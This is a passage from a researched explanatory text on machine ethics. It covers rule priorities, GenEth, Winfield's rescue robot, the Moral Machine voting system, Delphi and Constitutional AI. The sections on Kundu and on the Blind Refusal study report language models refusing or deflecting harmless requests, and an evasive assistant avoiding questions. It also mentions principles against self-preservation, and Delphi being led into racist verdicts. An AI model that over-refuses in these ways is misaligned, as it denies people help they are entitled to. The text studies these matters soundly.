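Some facts may change the ranking of the rules. Suppose the truck is a petrol tanker on a crowded street, and the object ahead is very probably a cat. A programmer might then want the truck rule to rank above the child rule. Horty's version of default logic allows this, because it includes rules whose conclusions are about which rules take priority.

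### Why priorities between pairs are not enough

Twenty rules form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and a programmer may have to set a priority for each pair that can conflict. If ten rules favour hard braking and the other ten oppose it, 100 pairs conflict. She could instead rank all 20 rules in one list, which would settle every pair at once.

Even a complete set of priorities can fail when three rules apply together. Suppose a car has different rules for a road with two lanes in the same direction. A deer ahead is a reason to brake hard, a truck close behind is a reason to move into the next lane, and a cyclist alongside is a reason to hold speed and course. The decision is easy when only two of these rules apply.

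| Situation | Sensible action | Priority it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deer and truck, no cyclist | Change lanes | Truck rule above deer rule |
| Truck and cyclist, no deer | Hold speed and course | Cyclist rule above truck rule |
| Deer and cyclist, no truck | Brake hard | Deer rule above cyclist rule |

When the deer, the truck and the cyclist are all there, each rule loses to one of the others, so the program discards all three. No single ordering of the rules fits all three priorities. Each priority was right for its pair, but it depended on a safe way out that the third road user now blocks, so the programmer has to judge the combination separately. Twenty rules form 1,140 groups of three, though most will not cause this problem.

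Priorities also cannot add reasons together. In the points scheme for braking, the car braked for the cat when there was only a truck behind or only children aboard, but kept going when there were both. No ranking of three rules gives this result. If the cat rule ranks highest, the car always brakes. If the truck rule or the children rule ranks above it, the car keeps going whenever that rule applies, even if the other doesn't. The programmer would need a fourth rule for a truck and children together. Weights handle this case better, but they fail when the same feature counts for an action in one case and against it in another.

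### GenEth: learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

A programmer can work out priorities from cases on which experts agree, instead of setting them herself. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program to do this. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how the program questions ethicists about particular cases and derives a general principle from their verdicts. The Andersons had found in earlier work that fixed weights could not capture how duties interact.

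GenEth represents each morally relevant feature as a duty to increase or reduce something. It describes an action by a list of whole numbers, one per duty, that show how far the action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative). A case is the difference between the lists for two actions.

One of their examples closely resembles Floridi's. A driver is alone in the car with a bale of hay ahead and no way to change lanes. The driver starts to brake, but a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The question is whether an automated system should take control.

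| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The verdict was that the system should take control, although this overrides the driver. GenEth's task is to find a principle that gives the right verdict in this case and all the others. The principle consists of alternative clauses, and it prefers action *a* to action *b* if at least one clause holds. Clause *i* holds if

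Δd₁ ≥ vᵢ,₁ and Δd₂ ≥ vᵢ,₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vᵢ,ₙ

where Δd is the difference between *a* and *b* on a duty, and v is the smallest difference that the clause accepts.

At the start, every minimum v is so low that the principle accepts any preference. GenEth then creates a wrong answer for each case by swapping the two actions, and raises the minimums until the principle rejects all the wrong answers. If the principle now rejects a right answer too, GenEth adds another clause that accepts it. When two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to supply a missing feature or a finer scale. This partly solves the problem that nobody can list all the features in advance.

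GenEth produced a principle with five clauses from six driving cases. An action is preferable if it does better by at least 1 on staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm. It is also preferable if it does better on staying within the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on preventing harm. The last clause makes the driver's autonomy the deciding factor when no other duty is much worse off. People can read the principle and trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, though it does not rank the duties.

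People can also find mistakes in the principle. Suppose a driver leaves her lane to avoid a child, and the system could take control and steer back. On the Andersons' scales, taking control might score 2 better on staying in lane and 4 worse on harm. The clause about lanes sets no limit on harm, so it ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone. But if we compare the actions the other way round, the clause about harm ranks leaving her alone above taking control. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases do not cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle. An ethicist's verdict on this case would correct it, but only after somebody had thought of the case.

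To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered assisted driving, search and rescue, reminders to take medicine, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One driving question repeated the hay bale case but removed the vehicle behind, and a test of competence should include changes of this kind.

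The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The Andersons also chose fields where they expected ethicists to agree. They think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so by their standard a car should not choose between Misselhorn's two groups of pedestrians.

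### Decision trees for machines that spare animals

In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at a Swiss business school, uses a simpler method. He begins with the machine's task and the actions available to it, then connects them with a series of yes-or-no questions. The designer adds a note to each question explaining the moral, economic or safety assumption behind it. Bendel recommends 10 to 20 questions, each of which the machine must be able to answer with its sensors.

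The first test in Bendel's decision tree for a car is whether an object is less than 40 metres ahead. He says a formula should replace this fixed distance because it is too short at high speed and too long at low speed. If the object is a person, the car makes an emergency stop. For animals, the car avoids large ones and takes special care with rare ones, but does not brake for insects or molluscs because that would make driving impractical. Bendel adds that emergency braking must take account of tailgating cars.

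This kind of tree is easy to read because it leaves out most combinations. Twenty yes-or-no questions arranged in a tree lead to at most 21 endpoints, compared with 1,048,576 rows in the full table. But a fact that matters on several branches has to appear on each of them. If a truck behind should change the response to a cat, a dog and a deer, the designer may have to ask about the truck three times and can easily miss one.

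The method is better suited to a robot vacuum cleaner. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes one that spares ladybirds. The robot uses a decision tree to check whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. The robot can carry on if it meets a cat, which is too large to suck up, but it must stop for a ladybird. Bendel proposes detecting ladybirds with a colour sensor and software that looks for spots and then checks the whole shape, since a piece of pizza may also be red with spots.

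Bendel calls the moral assumptions in the tree crude and does not claim the tree is complete. He thinks this is acceptable because manufacturers can sell different versions, including one that sucks up spiders for owners who want that. In a private home, he argues, only the owner's morality counts, so nobody needs to agree on a global ethics before building such a machine. This explains whose values the robot will follow, but it is a weak argument about what the robot should do. If a spider has moral status, it keeps that status even when the owner, who alone chooses the version, dislikes spiders.

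Bendel's group later applied the idea outdoors. According to Robophilosophy's *Robots that Spare Animals*, the group developed HAPPY HEDGEHOG between June 2019 and January 2020, a prototype robot mower that has a thermal camera and stops when it detects a hedgehog. The prototype had obvious weaknesses. Robophilosophy's *The Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026) reports that Bendel now proposes a separate discipline for machines that encounter animals.

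### A robot that could save one but not always two

The roboticist Alan Winfield built a robot that works out the consequences of its actions and then applies a rule to them. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu imagine a person walking towards a hole while a robot stands nearby. The robot simulates each possible action and scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

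| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a collision to keep the person out of the hole.

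Winfield and his colleagues tested the rule with small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second robot that could not detect the hole stood in for the person. Every half-second, a simulator on a laptop predicted the results of about 30 possible actions over the next 10 seconds and compared them. When the first robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, the first robot intercepted and rescued it in every run.

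The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In the remaining 14 or so runs, it rescued neither. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of these failures as dithering. The simulation gave no reason to choose one stand-in over the other, so the robot tried to save both and ran out of time. When it succeeded, it was because small differences in where and when the robots started made one stand-in appear to be in danger first.

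The robot would probably have done better by tossing a coin to choose which stand-in to save, since it was reliable when it had only one to save. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not just an engineering one. Leaving it out was reasonable in an experiment, but a manufacturer could not do the same. Without a rule for ties, who is saved depends on chance, and in this experiment the robot often saved neither stand-in.

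In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield says the robot has a consequentialist ethics, though he does not claim that it is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. He says it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. A simulator can estimate whether someone will fall into a hole more easily than whether an action breaks a promise or shows disrespect.

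Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two attempts to give real robots moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own.

### When hand-written rules are the right choice

Rules are the best method when a machine works in a closed or nearly closed setting, only a few features matter, and someone needs to inspect or prove what it will do. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine may meet these conditions, but a car in city traffic does not. Kuipers (2018) writes in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that rules are simple, clear and easy to explain, and that computers can apply them efficiently, but that in practice they always have exceptions and unintended consequences.

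Developers can prove how a rule program will behave, which is the hardest of its advantages to match with a learned system. A computer can run a small rule program on every combination of 20 yes-or-no features in seconds, checking that every situation leads to exactly one decision and that nothing defeats the child rule. This proves what the program does with the features it receives, but not that the rules are right or that the camera has recognised the child.

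The rules also do not have to cover all of morality. Misselhorn cites the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who deny that principles without exceptions could cover all of it but accept that principles can cover part. The rules for a vacuum cleaner only have to cover the part that concerns small animals on the floor.

When the method fails, it usually does so in one of four ways.

| Failure | Symptom | Example |
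|---|---|---|
| Rigid verdict | The decision stays the same when a plainly relevant fact changes | The car stops for a cat although a truck is close behind |
| Silent gap | The machine acts, but its log shows no rule that applied | A child at the roadside is about to run after a ball, and the rules cover only objects in the road |
| Undefined word | A small change in a sensor reading reverses the decision, or two engineers classify the same scene differently | A shape in the road "may be a child" |
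| Clashing or tied priorities | The machine hesitates or switches back and forth, or its decision changes when someone reorders the rules | Winfield's robot tries to save two stand-ins and reaches neither |

Undefined words are the hardest to repair, because a precise definition may still be wrong. Suppose a programmer decides that an object "may be a child" if the vision system puts the chance at 1% or more. In the invented figures for weighing a cat against a person, hard braking adds a 0.001% chance of a death on a quiet road, and a 10% chance with a truck close behind and children in the back seat. If braking is certain to save a child who would otherwise die, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is a child is greater than the added risk. With a fixed threshold of 1%, the car would ignore a shape on an empty road that had a 0.5% chance of being a child, but would brake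 in front of a truck for an object that was 98% likely to be a cat and 2% likely to be a child. The programmer can fix this by giving the program the probability, but the program then has to weigh risks as well as apply rules.

### Combining rules with learned systems

Kuipers thinks that moral decisions depend on distinctions too complex for simple rules, and that machines can acquire these distinctions only by learning. He proposes a hybrid in which fast responses to familiar patterns handle urgent decisions, slower reasoning reviews the results, and learning gradually improves both. The design uses rules alongside memories of particular cases and stories about them. Misselhorn describes a simpler hybrid, in which designers fix a framework of values and the machine learns how to apply it in its own setting. In 2022 she considered such hybrids promising but still at an early stage.

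The learned part could be a language model that classifies what is in a described scene as an animal, a truck or a possible child. A rule program could then determine what to do. People could still inspect and test the rules exhaustively, and the model would handle the words that nobody can define completely. But if the model classifies a child in a cat costume in the road as only a cat, the program will apply the rule for cats to a child, even though it is working correctly.

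The parts can also work the other way round, with the model proposing an action and a rule program blocking it if it breaks a rule. This limits the damage from a bad proposal, but the rule program still needs information about what is in the road. It also needs a safe alternative, and there may not be one when a truck is close behind.

Researchers have mostly worked on the two parts separately. Vishwanath and Slavkovik mention a project that automated Kantian ethics in deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, and others that used language models to make ethical choices in text-based scenarios. They describe no system that combines a formal logic with a language model, though they suggest that logical definitions of norms could help where human consensus is not enough. Developers do give language models a few strict rules in ordinary language, but the model has to interpret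 those rules itself, so nobody can check case by case whether it follows them, as they can with a small rule program.

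## Training a system on human judgements and written principles

Bottom-up design starts from examples, which a programmer can collect even for a concept they cannot define, such as cruelty. Researchers have used people's choices between outcomes, their judgements of actions described in words, and, more recently, the judgements of a language model given a written principle.

### Letting a million people vote

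Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's survey data to build a system that could make ethical decisions for a self-driving car. They intended it only for cases where the car can't avoid harm by technical means and the law doesn't determine what to do. The method has four steps.

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.
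2. A program learns a separate set of weights for each voter. There are 23 weights, covering 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they are inside the car, and whether they are crossing legally.
3. The program averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In a dilemma, the car scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The second step uses the formula

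P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where x and z are the lists of features of two outcomes and β is the voter's list of weights. The dot means that the program multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds up the results. Φ turns the total into a probability, so that a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 1 gives 84%. If a voter's weights put saving a girl 0.5 above saving a man, the formula predicts that she will save the girl about 69% of the time. The program searches for the weights that make her actual answers most probable.

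The averaging step saves time, because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million separate models. It also avoids a dispute over which voting rule to use. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the outcome with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under all the common rules, including a simple count of first choices.

With two outcomes to choose from, the averaged model picked the same winner as a slower vote among the individual models in 98.2% of test cases. Averaging therefore rarely changed the result, but this figure does not measure whether the choices were right, or even whether they were what the voters wanted, since nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would have voted in those cases.

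Averaging can let one voter's strong preference outweigh the weak preferences of a majority, which this test could not reveal. Suppose two voters lean towards saving a man by 0.2 each, and a third leans towards saving a girl by 1. The average favours the girl by 0.2, so the car saves her, although two of the three voters would rather save the man. The slower vote gives the same result because it also counts a confident prediction for more than a less confident one. Even if strong preferences should count for more, as some people think, the program infers strength from how consistently a person answers, and the average voter answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with artificial voters, the program found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers from each voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100.

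The same approach looks better in a smaller setting. Some of the researchers also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike visitors to a website about imaginary crashes, these voters understood the problem and had to live with the results.

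### Interactions that simple weights miss

The voting system assumes that the effects of features add up. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested that assumption on 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They compared models that add up feature weights with a neural network, which can learn any interaction between features given enough data.

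| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both of these (22 numbers) | 75.6% |
| Both, plus added principles and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network (over 3,000 numbers) | 76.8% |
| The majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows the highest possible score, because no single answer to a dilemma can match everyone when people disagree. Simple weights came within five percentage points of that score. Interactions therefore matter much less on average than the count of 1,048,576 situations might suggest, but in some dilemmas they reverse the verdict.

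To find those dilemmas, Agrawal and colleagues looked for cases where the simple model disagreed with the neural network. They did not rely on the simple model's largest errors because, with so much data, those are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did, so the first result was probably noise. The neural network was less affected by one odd result because it had learned from all the decisions together.

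The simple model's predictions differed most from people's choices when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The model added a penalty for crossing illegally to a penalty for swerving, and the sum exceeded the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such case it predicted that about 70% of people would choose to hit the person, but only about 30% did. The researchers corrected this by adding a general principle in favour of humans over animals. They then had to add an exception for criminals, because people were less willing to save them at a dog's expense. In a follow-up experiment, participants saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than other humans when the alternative was a dog.

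Another interaction concerned children. Suppose the car must hit either a girl or an old woman. Under a scheme of simple weights, adding an adult woman to each side should not change people's answers, because the two additions cancel out. The answers stayed much the same when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, people were more likely to choose to hit her side if an adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who does not know she is doing wrong, but not the adult. Their follow-up experiment mostly confirmed this, with three of the four expected differences statistically significant.

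Both patterns improve the prediction, but a designer might want to keep only one of them. Blaming a child less for crossing at a red light is reasonable. Giving criminals less protection is much harder to defend, and German law would not allow a car to do so when choosing between humans. A system that learns from people's choices will pick up both patterns unless someone intervenes. In the researchers' final model, a designer can find the exception for criminals and delete it. The neural network is equally accurate, but the exception is harder to find among its 3,000 numbers.

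### Delphi and the verdicts of ordinary language

The voting system could consider only the features on its list. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that judged any action a visitor typed in. The researchers had trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgements about situations described in words.

Delphi could respond to exceptions that nobody had entered as rules. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of ignoring a phone call from one's boss. Delphi called this bad, both in general and "during workdays", but accepted it "if I'm in a meeting", an exception that someone would have had to write into a rule-based program.

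The headline figure of 90 per cent is a poor guide to how Delphi would do on hard cases, because a system can score highly by agreeing with people about easy ones. According to Discover, the researchers reported that Delphi struggled with actions that might be illegal. Being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might, and many people would forgive a parent who steals money to feed hungry children. Floridi had ordinary exceptions like these in mind.

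Visitors soon found stranger errors. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements and to approve of genocide. Within days the website added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept conditions before asking anything. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* adds that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. Delphi's answers seem to have depended partly on how a phrase sounded, and its training data probably contained few judgements about presents costing millions of dollars.

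*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a system which predicts moral verdicts also prescribes them. A user who asks a question and is told "It's wrong" has received moral advice, even if the researchers only meant to predict what most people would say. The paper also objects to assuming that future technology must depend on automated moral judgements that people have no part in making.

One can defend a research tool that reports "most people in our sample would object" on the grounds that a prediction becomes a prescription only if someone treats it as one. An opinion poll, for example, predicts a vote without telling anyone how to vote. This defence fails for Delphi, whose website gave verdicts without saying whose they were, and for the voting system, which goes further than Delphi by turning the prediction directly into a decision.

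Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), more than three years after the website opened. They note that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions. By then, general-purpose language models had largely taken over Delphi's role. These models can give reasons, ask for missing facts and decline to give a verdict, and their developers use more than collected verdicts to shape how they answer.

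### How training on written principles works

The usual way to shape a language model's answers was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Nobody can read the values this instils, because they are implicit in thousands of comparisons.

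The AI company Anthropic developed an alternative called Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a model applies them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a supervised stage followed by a reinforcement stage. In the supervised stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then trains on the improved versions. People can read the principles, and can change them without collecting new human comparisons.

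*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the reinforcement stage in detail. An invented example shows how it would work for a question about a cat and a child.

1. The developers collect questions, such as "My cat scratched my toddler. How do I teach it a lesson?"
2. A language model writes two answers. One recommends shutting the cat outside on a freezing night, and the other recommends keeping the two apart and asking a vet.
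3. A feedback model receives the question, both answers and a principle, such as "choose the answer that avoids needless suffering". It gives each answer a probability of being the better one, perhaps 5% and 95%.
4. A preference model trains on many such comparisons until it can give any answer a score.
5. The language model writes new answers, and training adjusts it so that answers with high scores become more likely.

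Like the voting system, the preference model uses the difference between two options' scores to predict which one a judge will choose. But it bases its scores on the whole text instead of 23 features, and the judge is a model that is given a principle.

A written principle affects the finished model only through training, which adjusts the model's numbers to make some answers more likely than others. When someone later asks about a cat, the model can answer without looking up the rule about suffering. As a result, the method can cover cases that the principles never mention, but nobody can be certain that the model will apply a principle in a new case.

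### One principle or many

Kundu and colleagues tested how detailed the principles had to be. They first wrote specific principles against five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They then tried a much shorter constitution whose only principle was to do what is best for humanity.

The general principle worked surprisingly well, but only in the largest model, which had 175 billion adjustable numbers. The preference model based on this principle was slightly worse than the specialised one at rejecting the five traits. It was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than a model trained on human judgements of harm, although nobody had given it examples chosen for that purpose. When the researchers added human judgements of helpfulness and used the result to train an assistant, people found it almost as harmless as one trained on principles specifically about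 harm.

A second assistant, trained without the judgements of helpfulness, became evasive and told people to consult human experts even about questions it could have discussed. People who compared its answers with those of other assistants marked it down for this, because they had been instructed to penalise evasion when both answers were harmless. It scored as the safest of all on an automatic measure of harmfulness, so a developer who relied on that measure would have trained the assistant to avoid questions.

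The short constitution also leaves the model to interpret "best for humanity". Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the interpretation depends on the model's training text and will vary with culture, language and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that bias in that interpretation may be hard to notice before deployment. It also repeats the finding that specific principles give developers better control over the values they target.

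A principle about humanity covers children but does not mention that they are especially vulnerable, and it does not cover animals. A model might still count a cat's pain because people care about cats, or because its training text treats cruelty as wrong, but the principle itself gives no reason to. Someone who wants the model to count the pain for the cat's own sake should say so in a specific principle.

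Even a detailed principle takes judgement to apply. "Avoid needless suffering" is more specific than "do what's best for humanity", but the feedback model still has to decide whether a night outdoors counts as suffering and whether it is needless. Kant's regress therefore still applies, and the model has to end it by relying on what it learned from its training text. This reliance lets the method avoid the problem that made hand-written rules fail, but it is also the part of the method that developers understand least.

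### Why some principles should be bright lines

A developer who writes specific principles must also decide which ones the model should weigh and which ones it should treat as bright lines. A bright line gives up some good answers in order to prevent some terrible ones. For a given kind of request, it is the better choice if

m × d > e × r

where m is the share of requests in which the model would wrongly help if it used its own judgement, and d is the harm each time. On the other side, e is the share in which it would rightly help, and r is the value of that help.

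A model should never produce sexual images of children, so e is zero and any risk of a mistake justifies the bright line. Mistakes are to be expected if the model weighs reasons, because it has only the user's word for the facts. Someone who wants an image can claim to be a police officer or a novelist and try a different story each time, and each story is another chance to succeed. With a bright line, the model refuses whatever the story.

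Questions about children's medicine are different. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model how much of a sedative a child can safely take before an operation. Using its judgement, the model rightly helps 9,990 of them and wrongly helps five who mean to misuse the answer. (These figures are invented.) Banning such answers would be worthwhile only if each wrong answer did about 2,000 times as much harm as a right answer did good. That is possible for a very dangerous drug but not for most medicines, so refusing to discuss children's medicine at all would mainly hurt sick children.

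An absolute ban on harming animals wouldn't work well either. A vet needs to know how to put down a dying dog, and a family with rats in the kitchen needs to get rid of them. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on whether it is necessary and how much the animal will suffer, which vary from case to case. A narrow ban, such as one on helping someone torture an animal for fun, would be easier to defend because it has no obvious exceptions.

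The user may also be a child. A model usually cannot tell who is writing, and many children will lie about their age to get an answer. A bright-line rule that applies only to children therefore still requires judgement, because the model must first decide whether the user is a child. A designer can apply the rule to everyone if adults would lose little by it. Otherwise the model has to use clues, such as a mention of homework, and consider what harm a mistake would do. A 13-year-old who asks whether it is dangerous to mix alcohol with painkillers still needs an honest answer, perhaps more urgently than an adult does.

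### Blind refusal

A model that treats too many things as bright lines will refuse requests unnecessarily. Earlier tests of unnecessary refusals used requests that only sounded harmful. In one example, from OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied a harder kind of request, in which the user really wants to break a rule that doesn't deserve to be obeyed. One of their examples is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. A mother might ask how to get round a ban on tenants with children.

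The researchers identified 34 reasons why people may not be obliged to follow a rule and sorted them into four categories: the authority has no right to make the rule, the rule's content is indefensible, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. They combined these reasons with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and families. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the requests, and automated checks removed any in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. This left 1,290 cases, including a control group in which the rule was just and a model should refuse the request.

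Pattison and colleagues sent the cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the answers into help, outright refusals, and deflections, which offered sympathy or alternatives without doing what the user asked. When the rule did not deserve obedience, the models refused or deflected 75.4% of the time. Some of these requests called for dangerous knowledge, which would be a separate reason to refuse, but the models still refused or deflected 59.6% of the time in the cases without it.

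The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, since they helped people evade just rules only 4.2% of the time. But they differed greatly. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to break bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to break good ones, so much of its helpfulness came from being permissive in general. The versions of GPT-5.4 helped with no more than 10.8% of requests to break bad rules. Gemini and Claude did best at considering whether the rule was legitimate, though no model helped often with breaking bad rules and rarely with breaking good ones.

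GPT-5.4, which sorted the answers, classified 57.5% of the responses to cases with a bad rule as discussing whether the rule deserved obedience, including more than half of the responses that failed to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the tested models can often reason about a rule's legitimacy but don't act on that reasoning. This resembles the gap between analytical and practical competence that Lazar, one of the researchers, had described. However, people who checked a sample of the answers found that GPT-5.4 overcounted such discussion. The tested models may therefore recognise bad rules less often than the figures suggest, in which case some of the refusals show a lack of understanding as well as a failure to act on it.

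A defender of the models could also object to how the study counts deflections. If the mother asks how to hide her child from the landlord and the model tells her how to challenge the ban in court, the study counts this as a failure to help. Yet that may be good advice, especially if she could lose the flat for lying. The researchers also chose cases in which the injustice was clear from the user's account, but a real user may leave out facts that would make the rule look sensible. This justifies some caution, but not a flat refusal when the request is harmless and the story is plausible.

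The result complicates Floridi's argument about unwritten exceptions. Training made these models generally reluctant to help people break rules, even though their developers had not given them a list of forbidden evasions to check each request against. Learning from examples can therefore make a model behave as if it had been given a rigid rule.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a possible remedy. Contractualism holds, roughly, that an action is right if the people it affects could agree to it. Working out what everyone would agree to takes too long, so the paper proposes that an AI system choose the method that suits each case. It might apply a familiar rule when the stakes are low, and work through each person's interests when the rule seems not to fit. A simple change to the instructions encouraged models to trade effort against accuracy in this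 way. However, the system must detect that a case is unusual before it switches to a slower method, and a model that refuses blindly has failed to detect this.

### Whether a machine will go on in the same way

All of these methods rely on the learner to extend its examples to new cases as people would. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil adding 2 is a reason for doubt. In premises:

1. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many ways of going on.
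2. People mostly go on in the same way because they share a form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the activities, needs and natural reactions that people have in common.
3. A machine does not share this form of life.
4. So a machine that agrees with people about the examples may still go wrong in new cases.

Suppose a system learns from examples that feeding a pet is right and killing one is wrong, and is then asked about a dog dying in great pain. Someone who has sat with a suffering animal may see at once that killing the dog could be kind. The examples do not determine the answer, and a system that has never suffered or cared for anything might conclude from them that killing the dog is wrong.

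The usual reply is that a language model learns from far more than a list of verdicts. Its training text includes letters, novels, veterinary advice and arguments about dying pets, which record much of the form of life that it does not take part in. Some evidence supports this reply. Agrawal and colleagues gave their network only counts of characters and a few facts about the crossing, yet with enough data it learned that people treat choices between humans and animals as a special kind. Delphi's verdict about the meeting is another sensible exception.

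But Delphi's verdicts on Christmas presents are what the objection would predict. They agreed with people about ordinary sums and went wrong where Delphi had few human examples to learn from. The argument therefore works better as a warning about unusual cases than as a proof that machines cannot learn morality. Its third premise is also a matter of degree, since people do not all share the same form of life. A farmer and a city child may apply "be kind to animals" to new cases very differently, and each may think the other has misunderstood it.

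### Whose standard to train for

Even a machine that generalised perfectly would need examples of the right behaviour. Developers often assume that a machine should do what a person should do in its position. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge machines and humans by the same standard, and whether they judge the machines' programmers by a different one.

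Researchers asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it ought to happen. In the last version, the questions were about programming a robot to divert it.

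| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Ought to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike. Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers, even when the question was still about the robot. Every robot needs someone to program it, so mentioning the engineers added no new information, but it seems to have made people think about the decision differently.

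Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object to turning it into a standing policy, or they may object to leaving such a choice to a machine at all. A designer might be able to meet the first objection with a different policy, but no amount of training will meet the second.

Several of the differences are weak. The difference between the robot and its engineers was clear on what ought to happen, but fell just short of statistical significance on what was permissible. Neither version that mentioned engineers differed significantly from the repairman version on what ought to happen. The story also did not specify whether the engineers had written rules or trained the robot on examples, and people might judge these differently. A majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so a robot that followed the majority would divert it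 whichever standard its designers chose. The choice of standard would change the decision only where opinion is more evenly divided.

That could still matter for systems that learn from surveys. The Moral Machine asked what a driverless car should do, not how an engineer should program it. If mentioning the engineers shifts answers by around ten percentage points, a system such as the voting one may have learned from answers to the wrong question. Whoever trains a car is choosing a policy for thousands of future emergencies and has time to think. The standard for programmers therefore fits this decision, and the people accountable for it, better than the standard for a driver who has half a second to react.

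## Testing whether a system judges or imitates

An examiner cannot look up how a trained language model treats children. To learn whether a child in the road changes its decision, and for the right reason, the examiner has to give it cases and compare the answers. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. May takes this as evidence of moral performance, but not of competence.

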